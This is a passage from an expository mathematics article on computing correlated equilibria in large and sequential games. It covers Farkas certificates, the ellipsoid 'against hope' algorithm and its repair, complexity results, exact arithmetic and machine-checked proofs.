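This problem always has a feasible starting point, x = 0 and r = b. If the smallest total error is zero, the x that achieves it solves the original system. If it is positive, the system is infeasible, and the certificate comes from the dual program:

maximize w·b subject to wA ≤ 0, w ≤ **1**.

By duality, the largest value of w·b equals the smallest total error, which is positive. The multipliers y = −w therefore satisfy yA ≥ 0 and y·b < 0.

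For the equations x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, the first equation forces both unknowns and its error term to be zero. The second then has an error of 1, so the smallest total error is 1. The dual program has the solution w = (−2, 1), which gives y = (2, −1), the certificate we found by hand.

The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, moves from corner to corner of the feasible region. At each corner it calculates multipliers to check whether a neighboring corner is better. At the final corner these multipliers are w, so finding the certificate takes no extra computation.

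Checking the answer is easier than finding it. We check a solution by computing Ax and comparing it with b, and a certificate by computing yA and y·b and looking at their signs. Either check takes about mn multiplications and additions for m equations and n unknowns, and we don't have to trust the software that produced the answer.

### A billion unknowns and 60 inequalities

A game with thirty players and two actions each has 2³⁰ action profiles, a little over a billion, and each profile's probability is an unknown. But there are only 60 incentive inequalities, two for each player. Each inequality involves half of the profiles, so writing them out would take about 32 billion coefficients.

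Because there are so few inequalities, some correlated equilibrium gives positive probability to at most 61 profiles. With slack variables, the system has 61 equations, one for each incentive inequality and one that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As we saw in the geometric proof of Farkas's alternative, a feasible system has a solution that uses only linearly independent columns. The columns here have 61 entries, so at most 61 of them can be independent, and at most 61 variables, including the profiles' probabilities, are positive in that solution.

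In *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010) credit Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi with the general result that some correlated equilibrium gives positive probability to at most one more action profile than there are incentive inequalities. A game with ten players and ten actions per player has 900 incentive inequalities, so it has a correlated equilibrium that uses at most 901 of its ten billion profiles.

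These simple equilibria are corners of the polytope of correlated equilibria. Listing all the corners is usually impractical. In *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria*, Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2014) study two-player zero-sum games in which each player has 2n actions. The number of corners grows factorially with n, although only n⁴ of them are Nash equilibria. We need only one corner, but we must find its 61 profiles without searching through a billion profiles.

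### The ellipsoid method "against hope"

Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden solved this problem in 2008 by turning the existence proof into an algorithm. Recall that a certificate against the existence of a correlated equilibrium would consist of multipliers y ≥ 0 that make W(s) negative at every profile s. After rescaling, this means

W(s) ≤ −1 for every s, y ≥ 0.

This dual system has over a billion inequalities for 30 players, but only 60 unknowns. We already know that it is infeasible. The algorithm searches for a solution anyway, using the ellipsoid method, and keeps a record of why each attempt fails:

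1. Start with a ball in the space of multipliers, large enough to contain part of the solution set if there were one.
2. Take the center y of the ball. If an entry of y is negative, use the condition that it must be nonnegative as the violated constraint.
3. Otherwise, compute each player's stationary distribution, as in the Markov-chain step of the existence proof, and let the players choose independently. W then averages zero. Any solution of the dual system would make this average at most −1, so "the average is at most −1" is a constraint that y violates.
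4. Cut away the half of the ball that the violated constraint rules out, and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. Repeat from step 2 with the new center.
5. Stop when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution set.
6. Use a small linear program to combine the product distributions from step 3 into an equilibrium.

Step 6 works because of Farkas's alternative. If the collected constraints are infeasible together with y ≥ 0, then some nonnegative weights, not all zero, combine the constraints into a contradiction. These weights are a certificate that the dual system is infeasible. If we rescale them to sum to 1 and use them to average the product distributions, the conditions on the weights ensure that the average satisfies every incentive inequality, so it is a correlated equilibrium.

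Farina explains that the ellipsoid method is normally used to find a point in a set, but here it identifies constraints that prove the set is empty. This is why Papadimitriou and Roughgarden called their algorithm "Ellipsoid Against Hope".

The algorithm requires a game with a compact description, because a full payoff table for 30 players would have 30 entries for each of a billion profiles. Jiang and Leyton-Brown state two conditions:

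- The numbers of players and of actions per player are at most polynomial in the length of the game's description.
- There is a polynomial-time method for computing a player's expected payoff when all players randomize independently.

Von Stengel gives the example of anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many other players choose each action, but not on which players do. With 30 players and two actions, each player's payoffs can be described with only 60 numbers. Expected payoffs are easy to compute because we can find the distribution of how many players choose each action by adding one player at a time. Many other compact games meet these conditions, including congestion games and games on networks where each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbors.

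### The numerical gap and its repair

The original analysis had a gap in step 5. The size of the starting ball and when it is safe to stop both depend on how many digits the constraints' coefficients have. The constraints from product distributions are averages of the original ones, and their coefficients can have many more digits. So an ellipsoid small enough to prove the original system infeasible may not be small enough to prove the collected constraints infeasible.

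A larger starting ball doesn't clearly help. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2010) explain in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* that a larger ball requires more precise constraints, which have longer coefficients and so require a still larger ball.

They also found a small game on which the algorithm can never succeed if it treats the players alike. Three players each choose 0 or 1. Everyone receives the number of players who chose 1, except that everyone gets 0 if all three do. Suppose each player independently chooses 1 with probability p. For one of them, choosing 0 pays 2p on average, and choosing 1 pays

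(1 − p)² + 4p(1 − p) = 1 + 2p − 3p².

These are equal only if 3p² = 1, so p = 1/√3, which is irrational. Stein and colleagues prove that this is the only correlated equilibrium that mixes distributions in which the players independently use the same strategy. If the algorithm starts from a ball that is symmetric between the players, it produces only mixtures of this kind with rational probabilities, so it fails however long it runs. The game also has equilibria with rational probabilities, since any profile in which exactly two players choose 1 is a Nash equilibrium, but the algorithm can't reach these without treating the players differently.

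Stein and colleagues repaired the algorithm for the case of approximate equilibria. They limited the size of the multipliers, which let them find a distribution from which no player gains more than ε by deviating, in time polynomial in the size of the game and log(1/ε). According to Jiang and Leyton-Brown, Papadimitriou acknowledged the flaw but expected to fix it without dramatic changes.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown's own solution replaces each product distribution with a single action profile. If W averages zero under the product distribution, it must be at least zero at some profile. To find one, the algorithm goes through the players in order and fixes each player's action so that the average of W, given the actions fixed so far, stays at zero or above. Such an action always exists because the current average is a weighted average of the values that the player's different actions would give.

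Matching pennies shows how the method works. Each candidate lists the multipliers for switching from T to B, B to T, L to R and R to L, in that order. These candidates are chosen by hand, and the ellipsoid method would use others.

| Candidate | W at TL, TR, BL, BR | Probability of T, L | Profile found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 0, −4 | 1/3, 3/4 | TL |
| 1, 1, 2, 1 | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 1/2, 1/3 | BL |
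| 1, 3, 2, 1 | −2, 0, −2, 4 | 3/4, 1/3 | BR |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | −2, 6, −2, −2 | 3/4, 2/3 | TR |

In the last line, for example, fixing T gives an average of (2/3)(−2) + (1/3)(6) = 2/3, so we keep T. With T fixed, L gives −2 and R gives 6, so the profile is TR. Each candidate satisfies the constraints found in the lines above it but violates a new one. After four candidates, the constraints require W ≤ −1 at every profile. The four values of W always add up to zero in this game, so adding the constraints gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −4. The four constraints have equal weight in this sum, so the corresponding equilibrium gives each profile probability 1/4.

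The new constraints belong to the original dual system, so their coefficients need no more bits than before, and the gap disappears. The algorithm returns exact rational probabilities and, after a final step, uses no more profiles than Germano and Lugosi's bound allows.

"Polynomial time" here describes how the work grows with the size of the game, not how fast the algorithm runs on a particular game. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of N, the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions. For 30 players with two actions each and payoffs up to 10, the bound is about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ steps, far more than the number of profiles. But doubling the number of players to 60 multiplies the bound by about 64 and the number of profiles by about a billion. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that the bound can be improved, since they aimed only to prove that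 it is polynomial.

For large games where a rough answer is enough, Farina recommends methods in which simulated players learn from repeated play. The error of these methods typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so each additional decimal place takes a hundred times as many rounds. The number of steps in the ellipsoid method grows only with the number of decimal places.

### One equilibrium or the best one

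When we can write out the whole system, we can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff by solving a linear program. In many compactly described games, finding it is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that most experts consider intractable. Jiang and Leyton-Brown attribute the hardness result to Papadimitriou and Roughgarden.

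The dual system shows why the best equilibrium is harder to find. Let c(s) be the players' total payoff at profile s. By Farkas's alternative, no correlated equilibrium has an average total payoff of v or more exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies

c(s) + W(s) < v for every s.

To refute a candidate y, we need a profile where c(s) + W(s) is at least v. W averages zero under the stationary distributions, but this doesn't constrain c. Even for y = 0, we would have to check whether any profile has a total payoff of at least v, which can be hard when there are a billion profiles. Jiang and Leyton-Brown suggest choosing profiles with high payoffs whenever the algorithm has a choice, but this isn't guaranteed to find a profile that refutes y.

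The same problem arises when we ask whether an equilibrium can include a particular profile or produce given marginals. The existence proof no longer rules out every candidate certificate, and some candidates are genuine. The fast algorithm can therefore find an equilibrium in a huge game, but it doesn't determine which properties an equilibrium can have.

### Sequential games and richer deviations

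In a sequential, or *extensive-form*, game, players move in turn and may learn things along the way. A strategy is a complete plan for every situation the player might face. A player who sees one of 30 cards and then bets or folds has 2³⁰ plans, so there are too many incentive inequalities to list. In a *normal-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator recommends a whole plan to each player at the start, and no player can gain by switching from any recommended plan to another.

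We can make the problem easier by considering fewer deviations. With two cards, high and low, we can write a plan as two numbers, x₁ for the high card and x₂ for the low one, where 1 means bet and 0 means fold. The deviation "with a low card, do what the plan recommends for a high card" replaces x₂ with x₁, so it is linear. The deviation "with a low card, fold if the plan recommends betting on both cards, and otherwise obey" replaces x₂ with x₂ − x₁x₂, so it is quadratic.

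Farina and Pipis (2024), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, extended the ellipsoid method to linear deviations. A linear deviation always leaves some mixed strategy unchanged, and a linear program can find this strategy, which takes the place of the stationary distribution. A player may have too many plans to try each one when fixing that player's choice, but by Carathéodory's theorem the strategy is a mixture of only a few plans, so it is enough to try those. Farina and Pipis call the result a "good-enough response" to the candidate. They prove that finding the best response instead is NP-hard, even for simpler deviations that ignore the recommendation.

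*Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024) handles a wider class of games in which even testing whether a proposed linear deviation is valid can be intractable.

Finding a strategy that a nonlinear deviation leaves unchanged is generally intractable. In *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) instead use a distribution over strategies whose average is the same before and after the deviation. For example, the map φ(x) = 1 − x² on the numbers from 0 to 1 leaves only (√5 − 1)/2 unchanged. But it exchanges 0 and 1, so a fair coin toss between them has an average of 1/2 both before and after. In general, one can start at any point, apply φ repeatedly and choose one of the first M points at random. Applying φ then changes the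 average by at most the distance between the first point and the (M + 1)th, divided by M. To reach high precision faster, Zhang and colleagues find the distribution with a second ellipsoid method that runs inside the main one.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to games with a fixed number of players and quadratic payoffs that are concave in each player's own strategy. Its algorithm nests three ellipsoid methods.

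| Result | Deviations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Farina and Pipis | linear | polynomial in N, log u and ψ, for an exact equilibrium |
| Zhang and colleagues | k-dimensional | polynomial in n, k and log(B/ε) |
| Anagnostides and colleagues | k-dimensional, quadratic payoffs | polynomial in d, k and log(1/ε), for payoffs and deviations of bounded size |

Here n is the number of players, and d is the number of coordinates needed to describe a strategy. N is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of coordinates, and Farina and Pipis's equilibrium uses at most N profiles. The payoffs take up to log u bits to write down, and the inequalities that define the strategies and deviations take up to ψ bits each. B bounds how quickly payoffs can change, and ε is the permitted error. The number k measures the variety of deviations and is polynomial in d when the deviations are polynomials of a fixed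 degree.

The problem becomes much harder if players can use every deviation. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is *PPAD-hard* in two-player games with concave quadratic payoffs, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. The result applies to algorithms that must list a polynomial number of profiles. In their construction, one player chooses a point x and wants it to be close to the other player's point y, while the other wants y to be close to f(x). A Nash equilibrium has x = y = f(x), so finding one means finding a fixed point of f. A correlated equilibrium can spread over several points, but for a suitable f, the solution to a hard fixed-point problem can still be recovered from any list of limited length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied a central idea of the proof.

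Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) show in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* that finding a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a sequential game is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. Their algorithm returns an equilibrium whose number of profiles is at most quadratic in the size of the game. Finding one that small is PPAD-hard, even with two players. It remains open whether an algorithm could be faster if it could return a larger equilibrium.

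Games that move between states for a fixed number of rounds are a more favorable case. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), Anagnostides and colleagues report an efficient algorithm for such games when the number of players is also fixed.

Finding the best equilibrium is harder still. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* that deciding whether some normal-form correlated equilibrium reaches a given total payoff is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also construct a game of modest size whose best equilibria all require exponentially many profiles. The best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium in ordinary games written out in full, but unless two standard complexity classes are equal, it is harder to find in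 sequential games with many players.

If the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches that decision, the same question is NP-complete. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this version when there are two players and both see every chance event.

### Rounding errors and exact fractions

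Most solvers use rounded decimal or binary numbers, which can change the answer when a system is close to the boundary between feasible and infeasible. In the game with actions T, B, L and M, suppose row plays T half the time and column plays M with frequency m. The outsider earns an average of 9m − 5 from the fees, and the frequencies fit a correlated equilibrium when m is exactly 5/9. If we round 5/9 to 0.5556, the outsider appears to earn 0.0004, which gives a false certificate of infeasibility.

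The opposite error is also possible, because solvers usually accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a small tolerance, often about one millionth. If m exceeds 5/9 by 10⁻⁸, no equilibrium fits the frequencies, but the best distribution violates column's incentive inequality by only 9 × 10⁻⁸, so the solver may accept it.

A certificate with small errors can still be valid if it has some margin. Suppose the unknowns are probabilities that add up to 1, and no entry of yA is below −δ. Then yAx is at least −δ for every possible x, so the system is infeasible if y·b is less than −δ, even if some entries of yA are slightly negative. Errors of a millionth don't matter when m = 3/4, where the outsider earns 7/4, but they do matter when m is barely above 5/9.

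Exact fractions avoid rounding errors. A practical approach is to use an ordinary solver to find which unknowns are positive and which constraints hold with equality, then solve those equations again in exact arithmetic. If the result passes an exact check, it is valid despite the solver's rounding. Otherwise, the solver picked the wrong unknowns or constraints, and we have to continue the search with greater precision.

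The fractions can't become arbitrarily long. By Cramer's rule, each probability at a corner of the polytope is a ratio of two determinants. A k × k determinant whose entries are whole numbers between −u and u is at most (u√k)ᵏ in absolute value. With 30 players, two actions each and payoff differences of at most 100, k is at most 61, so each probability is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most 177 digits. The same argument applies to certificates, because the conditions yA ≥ 0 and y·b = −1 also form a linear system. If a certificate with m multipliers exists, then one exists whose entries are ratios of determinants with at most m rows.

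### Machine-checked proofs

Checking a certificate requires only the easy half of Farkas's alternative, while the hard half guarantees that every infeasible system has one. Dvorak and Kolmogorov's proof, mentioned earlier, covers both halves in the proof assistant Lean.

*Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* states the equality form in one line, as the claim that "some x solves the system" and "some y is a certificate" have different truth values, meaning that exactly one of them is true.

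*Formalization of Optimality Conditions for Smooth Constrained Optimization Problems* (2025) contains another Lean proof, for real numbers. Its authors had planned to follow the textbook proof, but it analyzes the individual entries of vectors and matrices, which made it awkward to formalize. They used the geometric route instead, with Carathéodory's theorem to show that the cone is closed.

An earlier proof in Isabelle builds on a formally verified simplex algorithm, which either finds a solution or detects that none exists. Proof assistants also use certificates routinely. Lean's *linarith* command, for example, proves linear inequalities by searching for multipliers that produce a contradiction. The search program doesn't have to be verified, because Lean checks the resulting sum itself.
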